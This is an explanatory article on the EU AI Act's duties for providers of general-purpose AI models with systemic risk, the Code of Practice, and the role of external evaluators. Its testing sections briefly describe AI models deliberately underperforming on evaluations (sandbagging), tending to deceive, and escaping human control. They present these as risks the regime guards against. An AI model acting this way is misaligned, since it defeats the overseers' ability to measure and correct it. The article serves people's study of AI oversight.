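# The EU AI Act's scientific panel and the external assessment of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

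## What the AI Act asks of the largest AI models, and who checks

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. A shorter chapter covers the models inside such products. It places extra duties on the companies that provide the most capable models, which must evaluate them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Three outside parties can check that work: independent evaluators whom a company brings in under a voluntary code, a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

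### Models, providers and systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model), such as the large language models behind chatbots, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The full definition, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a page of the non-profit's online edition of the Act, excludes models in research, development or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. Small size alone does not exempt a model. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a slimmed-down variant of a larger GPAI model still counts as a GPAI model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

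The provider is the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The definition in the Future of Life Institute edition covers free models as well as those sold. Under European Commission guidance, the rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A business that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. According to the same FAQ, the rules also cover some models that a company runs only internally, if they are essential to a service it offers others or if their use affects the rights of people in the EU.

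Systemic risk has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, which seems to exclude harms that any modest model could cause just as easily. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on a model.

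### How a model comes under the extra duties

Under Article 51, a GPAI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, *Article 51*, version of 27 July 2026). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim is to cover the most advanced models at a given time, so the models in this class can change as the field advances. In 2024 the Commission counted only "a handful of companies" that developed such models.

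The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer, so the process can start without anyone measuring the model's capabilities. Computation is a rough proxy for capability, but a company can calculate it from its training plans. Article 52 therefore requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it, and the second deadline can fall before training ends.

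When it submits its notification, a provider can argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to reject arguments that lack sufficient support. Technology's Legal Edge reported that under the 2025 guidelines the argument must also rest on the model's capabilities. On that reading, a provider could not succeed by conceding that its model is highly capable and pointing to the safeguards around it.

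The threshold can also miss very capable models, because better algorithms may make it possible to train them with less computation. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to revise the number. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, without a new law, but the European Parliament or the Council of member-state governments has three months to object and can extend that period by three more. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

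The Commission can designate individual models that the threshold leaves out, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it. It must use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a reproduction of the annex, begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission may estimate computation from the cost, duration or energy use of training, which helps where a developer has not disclosed the figure. Other criteria, which the European Commission lists in its guidance, include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment,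 so no single criterion is decisive.

A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it after six months, but only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

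### The four duties

All providers of GPAI models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained the model on, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) adds four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully, and the provider must document it.
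- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
- It must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. Where appropriate it must also inform national authorities.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

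Article 55 requires providers to "perform model evaluation", and that clause gives no role to anyone else. The article names no particular protocol, so the provider both chooses and runs the tests, within the limits of what counts as the state of the art. It also does not require an outside examination before release. The Act is stricter with certain high-risk AI systems, which must pass a third-party conformity assessment before they go on sale. For the largest models, the company that wants to sell the model makes the first judgement about its risk, and the authorities act alongside that judgement or after it.

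### The Code of Practice and its legal weight

Article 55 gives companies little detail about what would satisfy the Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides more. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover GPAI models generally, while the Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter commit, among other things, to writing a Framework for managing risk, submitting a Model Report to the AI Office and using external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) stresses that the Code is voluntary and that providers may comply with the Act by other appropriate means.

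Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the four duties until a harmonised standard replaces it. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A company that meets one receives a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must presume that it complies with the duties as far as the standard covers them. The Code confers no such presumption. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms this in its preamble, describing codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". A signatory that keeps its commitments can therefore use the Code to argue that it complies, but the Commission could still find that it has broken the law.

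The same amendment removed the Commission's power to strengthen the Code by approving it through a formal legal act. The old Article 56(6), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allowed the Commission to give an approved code "general validity within the Union". Since July 2026, the Commission only assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment.

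A provider that has not signed the Code has the same four duties. Under Article 55(2), it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act gives no template for this demonstration. The provider might hire outside evaluators as part of its own method, but it has not committed to do so under the Code, and Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators.

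The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included most of the leading Western developers, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and no Chinese developer was on that first list.

### The bodies around the provider

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal personality, so its legal acts are the Commission's. The Commission has exclusive competence over GPAI models, and national regulators therefore cannot open their own enforcement cases against a provider under the Act's chapter on those models.

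Representatives of the member states make up the AI Board, which the AI Office must inform or consult at certain steps. The scientific panel has up to 60 independent experts, whose task under Article 68 is to support enforcement. It can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that Jean Carberry chairs the Board and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

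External evaluators are organisations or individuals, independent of the provider, that test a model as part of the provider's commitments under the Code. Their role comes from the Code and they hold no public office, unlike the experts the Commission can appoint to evaluate a model on its behalf.

### The timetable

The duties on GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025 and bind any model released from that date. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

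Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The release date can therefore matter more than the risk, since a model released in July 2025 has two years to meet the rules, while a similar successor released in September 2025 had to meet them at launch.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The text that Parliament adopted in June, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does not amend the core rules on large models, which cover classification and provider duties (Articles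 51 to 55), the panel's mandate (Article 68) and the supervision of models (Articles 88 to 94). The 2027 deadline for older models is also unchanged.

Other amendments affect the bodies that do the checking. A new paragraph in Article 64 requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources for enforcement. The preamble adds that these should include enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the paragraph applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't guarantee a particular sum or number of posts. Member states that call on the scientific panel's experts may now have to pay them at the same rate as the Commission does. The amendments also allow model providers to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases.

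The largest change concerns AI systems. With some exceptions, only the AI Office now supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying GPAI model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. In these cases, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If a company sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office may therefore supervise both the chatbot and the model, with different powers over each. The new inspection powers apply to the supervision of the chatbot as a product, and the Omnibus added no equivalent powers to the articles under which the AI Office supervises the model.

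## What a provider must assess and report

Article 55 does not specify the steps of a risk assessment. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets them out for signatories. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that drafted it. The chapter contains ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. In a statement on the web edition of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they wrote it assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, which may be why it is so detailed.

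Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must carry out a full assessment at least before it places a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it sets itself, such as a given amount of training computation. Duties that apply before release are still unusual. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), fewer than one in three provisions on risk assessment apply that early.

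### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four specified risks, which Appendix 1.4 defines:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks arise when a model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
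- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at those who make high-stakes decisions.

Measure 2.1 also requires the signatory to look for other systemic risks. The signatory lists possible risks in the areas named in the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as public health and fundamental rights. Appendix 1.1 gives examples, including harm to public mental health, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. The signatory must consider past incidents and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel, and then decide which of the listed risks are systemic in the Act's sense. A provider could therefore consider how its model affects users' mental health, conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, and drop it from the rest of the assessment. It would have to describe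 this selection process in its Model Report.

The search covers a model's capabilities, its propensities and its affordances (Appendix 1.3). Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and affordances include the model's access to tools and the way the provider releases it. For each identified risk, the signatory then writes scenarios of how the harm might come about (Measure 2.2). It decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. Those choices affect the later tests because the scenarios determine what kind of attacker the testers have to imitate.

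### Gathering information and testing the model

For each risk, Measure 3.1 requires the signatory to gather information that does not depend on the particular model. The signatory might review the scientific literature, search incident databases, interview experts or forecast how quickly algorithms will improve. It must use the findings when designing the tests.

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice, which it defines by what providers of these models accept as best. The standard therefore has no fixed content and should rise as research advances. The signatory chooses the methods, provided they suit the model and the risk. Options include question sets, simulations, red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing) and human uplift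 studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. The signatory can also build model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait to study it. Some testing must be open-ended, so that it can reveal behaviour nobody was looking for.

### Quality standards for the tests

Appendix 3 sets the standards for tests in a full assessment. The lighter tests at trigger points don't have to meet them. Appendix 3.1 requires scientific rigour, which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

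Internal validity means the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. A signatory can show this by using large enough samples, repeating runs, and keeping test questions out of the training data, since a model that has already seen the answers will score too high. External validity means the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A model might behave well in a simulated office but differently when connected to a real company's files, so the glossary suggests documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions. Reproducibility means other people can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. An independent party can show this by repeating the test, or the signatory can give the AI Office the materials needed to repeat it.

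These definitions cover only the model's behaviour. A set of biology questions would have external validity if it accurately predicted how well a model answers similar questions from real users, but it would not show whether accurate answers help anyone build a weapon. The signatory has to address that in its risk modelling, the next stage of the assessment.

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A model can score low because the testers wrote poor prompts or gave it no tools. It can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must minimise both risks, for instance by giving the model more computation, training it further, or adding scaffolding, the software that lets a model work in steps and use tools. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their own scenarios and the conditions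 in which they expect people to use the model. A provider whose scenarios include only lone amateurs therefore has a lower minimum than one whose scenarios also include well-funded groups.

Tests must also cover the safeguards around the model (Appendix 3.3). The more a provider relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against people who try to break it. The provider must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has already got around it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare them across models.

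Under Appendix 3.4, the teams that run the tests must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Indicative qualifications include a doctorate or three years of relevant work. Teams need enough time, and the appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. They also need computing power, staff and engineering support, partly because software bugs and refusals by the model can make it look less capable than it is. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, testers may learn only that the model refuses to help, not how much it could help someone who got around the refusals.

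### From test results to a risk estimate

Measure 3.3 requires the signatory to model each risk by working out the pathways through which the model could lead to harm, using its earlier scenarios and the information it has gathered. Under Measure 3.4, the signatory then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a numerical range of probability and damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate".

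This stage matters because high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, as Vanschoren (2025) warned in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. A model with middling scores on general tests can still have dangerous tendencies, and its risk also depends on where and how widely people use it.

Two providers can follow the same measures and still produce estimates that are hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) found that evaluations of biological risk differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also found that providers pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, even though these may materially change a model's biological risk. An assessment can be sound for the public version of a model but leave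 such a programme largely unexamined.

### The provider's own thresholds

The chapter sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria and justifies them in its Framework. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include tiers, which are measurable levels defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. For other risks, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

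A provider may include estimates of probability and severity in a tier, but it doesn't have to. It can define a tier by a capability, such as completing a certain kind of cyberattack unaided, without stating what probability of harm it would tolerate. It must still take its risk estimates into account when deciding whether the overall risk is acceptable, and explain how its criteria ensure that it is.

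The signatory must also leave a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests, including under-elicitation, for improvements in the model after the assessment, and for the chance that someone will defeat the safeguards. The chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but does not fix its size.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It regarded the requirement to decide in advance as a protection, because providers then cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. The text supports that reading only in part, because Measure 1.3 allows signatories to update their Frameworks and sets no minimum interval between an update and the next release. However, a provider that relaxed a tier would have to log the change, explain it and send the new version to the AI Office.

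Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The signatory does not need the AI Office's approval at this point.

### The Framework and the Model Report

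A signatory reports its assessment to the AI Office in two documents. The Framework sets out the signatory's general method, and the Model Report applies it to a particular model.

| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | Test triggers, acceptance criteria, planned safeguards for each tier, and who is responsible | Description of the model, test results, safeguards, and the reasons for accepting the risk |
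| Deadline at the AI Office | Five business days after internal approval, which must come within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release | Release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the signatory is acting in good faith |
| Review | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it | Every six months for the most capable models, and whenever something materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk |
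| Publication | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | A summary, on the same condition |

The Framework must also include an estimate of when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This can give the AI Office early warning of more dangerous models. The yearly review covers whether the method still suits the signatory's models and whether the signatory has followed it.

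In the Model Report, the provider must justify in detail why it accepts the model's risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all relevant evaluation results, an account of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A reader can use the samples to check whether a low score reflects inability or another cause, such as a broken tool. The AI Office can ask for more samples. It receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

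A signatory that uses the 15-day extension must immediately submit an interim report containing the justification and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not include the test results, so for about three weeks the AI Office may have the provider's argument without the evidence for it, while the model is already on the market.

When a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its justification, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before putting the changed version on the market. After other developments, such as an incident or the discovery of a better test, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so. The six-monthly update is not required if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

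Measure 9.3 sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A signatory must send an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death. It has 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The public sees much less, because Measure 10.2 requires only summaries and lets the signatory remove commercially sensitive information and anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards. CSET criticised this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. Outside researchers may learn that a provider judged a risk acceptable but not see enough of the tests to dispute that judgment.

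### The internal check

The Code also requires an internal check. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The study focuses on Measure 8.1, which lists these roles, because it finds that this measure most needs clarification. It interprets the measure from its wording, legal context and purpose, relates it to practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist.

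Measure 8.1 describes one arrangement that is presumed sufficient. A board committee or another independent body oversees the company's processes for assessing and mitigating risk. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the processes and must not also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides risk assurance by reporting to the board or a similar body on whether the processes are adequate.

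The reporting line matters because an auditor who answered to the head of research would be judging a superior's work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes direct reporting to the board as supporting the auditor's independence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades frameworks on criteria that also include an internal audit function, as well as a risk officer who does not own the risks. Oversight bodies outside the board are a separate criterion, whereas Measure 8.1 accepts them as an alternative to a board committee.

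Risk assurance covers less than the risk assessment. An internal auditor can establish, without repeating any tests, that a company followed its Framework and gave its testers enough time. The findings go to the board, and the Model Report does not have to include them. In smaller companies, the board can carry out the periodic review itself.

### The links in a risk claim

A provider's conclusion that a risk is acceptable rests on a chain of separate claims. Suppose that a signatory is assessing whether its new model could help someone to make a biological weapon. Its case might run as follows:

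1. Test score: the model correctly answers 40% of a set of difficult laboratory questions (Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.1).
2. Elicitation: better prompts, tools or further training would not have raised that score much (Appendix 3.2).
3. Inference to real-world harm: a model with this ability would give an attacker little help beyond what is already available (Measures 3.3 and 3.4).
4. Threshold: the ability lies below the tier at which the provider's Framework calls for stronger safeguards (Measure 4.1).
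5. Acceptance decision: with the existing safeguards and a safety margin, the remaining risk is acceptable and the model can go on sale (Measures 4.1 and 4.2).

The validity argument is the reasoning that leads from a model's test score to a claim about its risk. Each step can fail even if the others hold. If a model scores 40% but a week of further training would raise its score to 70%, repeating the original test will give 40% again and still understate what the model could do. If the questions test only textbook knowledge, even the model's best possible score may reveal little about whether an attacker could succeed in a laboratory.

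A second team with good access can check the score and the elicitation by experiment. Inferring harm from the results also requires facts about attackers, laboratories and existing defences, many of which cannot be learned by testing the model. Deciding where to set the threshold and whether to accept the remaining risk is partly a judgement about how much danger a company may impose on other people.

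Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat too strong for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria and, under Measure 10.1, keep track of "key decisions" in the assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. But the chapter does not define a key decision, and a company may not think to record why its testers stopped when they did.

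## Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, both the signatory's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. A signatory is exempt from external testing if its model is no riskier than an earlier model or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator without success. An evaluator must not depend on the signatory for its finances, operations or management, and it must be free to reach its own conclusions.

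### When a signatory needs an evaluator

The duty is part of the full risk assessment, so the outside tests must take place before the model goes on the market. Evaluators may have to test the model again later, because a signatory must repeat the full assessment when, for example, new tools materially change what the model can do. The signatory can reuse earlier work that still fits the risk. The lighter tests that the signatory runs during development don't require an outside evaluator.

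Under the Code's wording, the duty applies to each systemic risk, and evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they test for. An organisation with expertise only in biological weapons could not cover cyber offence. A signatory therefore needs an evaluator or an exemption for each of the four specified risks and for any other systemic risk it has identified. One organisation with broad expertise could cover several risks.

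The signatory chooses the evaluator and does not need the AI Office's approval. An evaluator must have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and suitable information security. An evaluator that needs to see commercially confidential information must also agree to protect it.

The chapter does not specify who pays the evaluator's fee, but it requires the signatory to provide computing power and engineering support, so the signatory bears part of the cost either way. A single fee would not obviously make an evaluator financially dependent, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one AI company would be harder to defend as independent. The chapter sets no threshold for dependence, which leaves the AI Office to judge.

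External evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of access, information and time as internal teams, including, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Access must be "adequate", but the chapter doesn't define what is adequate for a given risk. One signatory might let evaluators send questions to the model through an interface, while another lets them examine its internal activity. People who could access a model's unreleased parameters may first have to pass a background check. The appendix doesn't require embedded evaluation, in which outsiders have employee-like access for an extended period.

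During these tests, the signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, the company might train its next model on the test questions, and the evaluators would have to write new ones.

### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to include any available reports from its external evaluators in the Model Report, for instance as links, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. The evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. The signatory must explain why it chose them. Related measures require it to describe the access and resources they had and to state whether their input influenced its decision to proceed. It can also arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access they had.

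The chapter does not require an evaluator to write a report. If the evaluator supplied only scores, the signatory might have no report to attach, but it would still have to include the scores among its test results.

An evaluator has no power to stop a release. If it finds that a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks, the signatory must take that into account but still decides whether the risk is acceptable. The public might not hear of a disagreement, because the published summary of a Model Report needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards and doesn't have to name the evaluators.

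If "no independent external evaluator was involved", a signatory must justify this in the Model Report. This wording may leave a gap, because a signatory that hired a biology evaluator but found nobody for cyber offence could argue that an evaluator was involved and that it need not document the failed search. The AI Office could still ask about the search, because signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments.

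### The exemption for similar models

A signatory can do without an external evaluator for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model with regard to that risk. Appendix 2.1 sets out what makes a model a safe reference:

- The model was on the market before the publication of the chapter in July 2025. Alternatively, it has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
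- The signatory knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the signatory's own models. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the signatory has all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

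Under Appendix 2.2, the signatory then compares the new model with the reference model:

- After identifying the risks, it must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks must all be equal or lower, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
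- There must be no known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The signatory makes this comparison itself, with a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and justifies it in the Model Report.

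The date in Appendix 2.1 widens the exemption, because a model from early 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it. An exempted model can apparently also become the reference for its successor, once its own assessment is complete and the AI Office has its Model Report. Each model in such a series could be slightly more capable than the one before. Appendix 2 requires no comparison with the first model, so small increases in risk could add up without an external evaluation.

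### The exemption after a failed search

The other exemption applies when a signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The chapter gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The chapter does not specify how long before release the search must begin.

A signatory that can't find a qualified outside evaluator doesn't have to postpone the release, but it must consider any additional uncertainty from the missing tests when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It would most naturally do this by widening the safety margin, which might mean adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model. The chapter sets no minimum adjustment, and a signatory could conclude that its existing margin is wide enough.

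### An invented example

Suppose a company has sold Model A since May 2025 and now wants to release Model B. On a lightweight biology benchmark, Model A scores 62% and Model B 61%. On a cyber benchmark, Model A scores 30% and Model B 48%. Both models have the same safeguards and access to tools.

For biological risk, the company foresees no new scenario and knows of no evidence that Model A is unsafe. It can therefore treat Model B as similarly safe and does not have to hire an outside biology evaluator. It would have to make the same comparison for loss of control and harmful manipulation.

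The 18-point gain on the cyber benchmark is too large to count as minor, so the company needs an external evaluator for cyber offence. It opens a public call for 20 business days and receives three replies. One applicant has never tested an AI model, and another refuses to protect confidential information, so neither qualifies. The third is qualified but cannot start until two months after the planned launch. The chapter has no explicit rule for this case. The company might claim that its search has failed, and the AI Office might reply that the company should have started earlier or waited for the third applicant.

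If the exemption applies, the company has to allow for what outside evaluators might have found. For example, its Framework might call for stronger safeguards once a model completes 55% of the cyber tasks. If the company's own testers got the model to complete 48%, skilled outsiders might have reached 55%, so the cautious course would be to install the stronger safeguards before the launch.

If researchers showed some months later that Model A could guide an amateur through a dangerous laboratory procedure, Model A might lose its status as a safe reference model. The company would then have six months to find another or to complete the work it had skipped for Model B, including the external biology evaluation. Model B could stay on sale during that time unless the new evidence made its own risk unacceptable.

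### Access and legal protection after release

Measure 3.5 provides for outside testing once a model is on the market, as part of the signatory's monitoring. The results can show whether a risk has become unacceptable or the Model Report needs an update. The signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the systemic risk;
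- that version's written reasoning, or chain of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and its chain of thought if available.

The signatory can provide access through an API, on its own premises or hardware, or by making the parameters available for download. It must publish the criteria by which it selects applicants, and it can set stricter ones for the version with the fewest safeguards. It does not have to provide this access for a model that is similarly safe or safer with regard to the same risk. It may examine the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and it may not train its models on the test inputs or outputs without express permission.

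Researchers who probe a model for dangerous behaviour may breach the company's terms of use, and the company could respond by closing their accounts or suing them. Signatories therefore promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The promise applies as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without express permission.
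- They do not intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not spread it and delete it as soon as they legally can.
- They do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public.
- They do not use their findings to threaten the signatory, its users or others in the value chain.
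- They follow the signatory's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under that procedure, a signatory may delay publication by up to 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It can ask for a longer delay only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

The protection restrains the signatory, but not a prosecutor or another company whose data a test exposes. It also refers to the evaluators who receive access under the measure, so a researcher who tests a public chatbot without applying might not be able to rely on it.

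### How the clause changed between drafts

The first draft, of November 2024, called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment and mentioned the AI Office as a possible tester. It left much undecided, and the drafters asked stakeholders when outside assessment might be unnecessary or counterproductive and how to allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) made external assessment a separate commitment and added much more detail.

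| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside work before release | Expert testing, possibly with a review of the provider's evidence | Systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations | Model evaluations |
| Exemptions | Not defined; the measure applied "as appropriate" | "Safely derived" or similarly safe models; no qualified assessor found | Similarly safe models; no qualified evaluator found |
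| Example of a search | None | Public call of at least two weeks | Public call of 20 business days |
| Start date | None | 2 November 2025 | No separate date |
| After release | Meaningful independent testing, as appropriate | API research programme with free credits | Free access that includes chains of thought |

The change in the first row of the table probably matters most. Under the third draft, outside evaluators would have assessed the systemic risk itself, and could have examined the reasoning that leads from a test result to a claim about harm. The final text requires them only to evaluate the model. An evaluator can now fulfil its role by reporting what the model can do, without considering whether that ability would help a real attacker.

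The exemption for similar models also became looser. The third draft denied it to any model with additional capabilities, modalities (such as images or audio) or affordances, whereas the final text allows minor gains in capability. Signatories also no longer have to provide access to similar models after release. They can now delay publication of findings by 30 business days, or about six weeks, rather than 30 days. The third draft required updated Model Reports to take account of new reports from outsiders who had tested the model after release. In the final text, Measure 7.4 covers only reports from evaluators who took part under Appendix 3.5.

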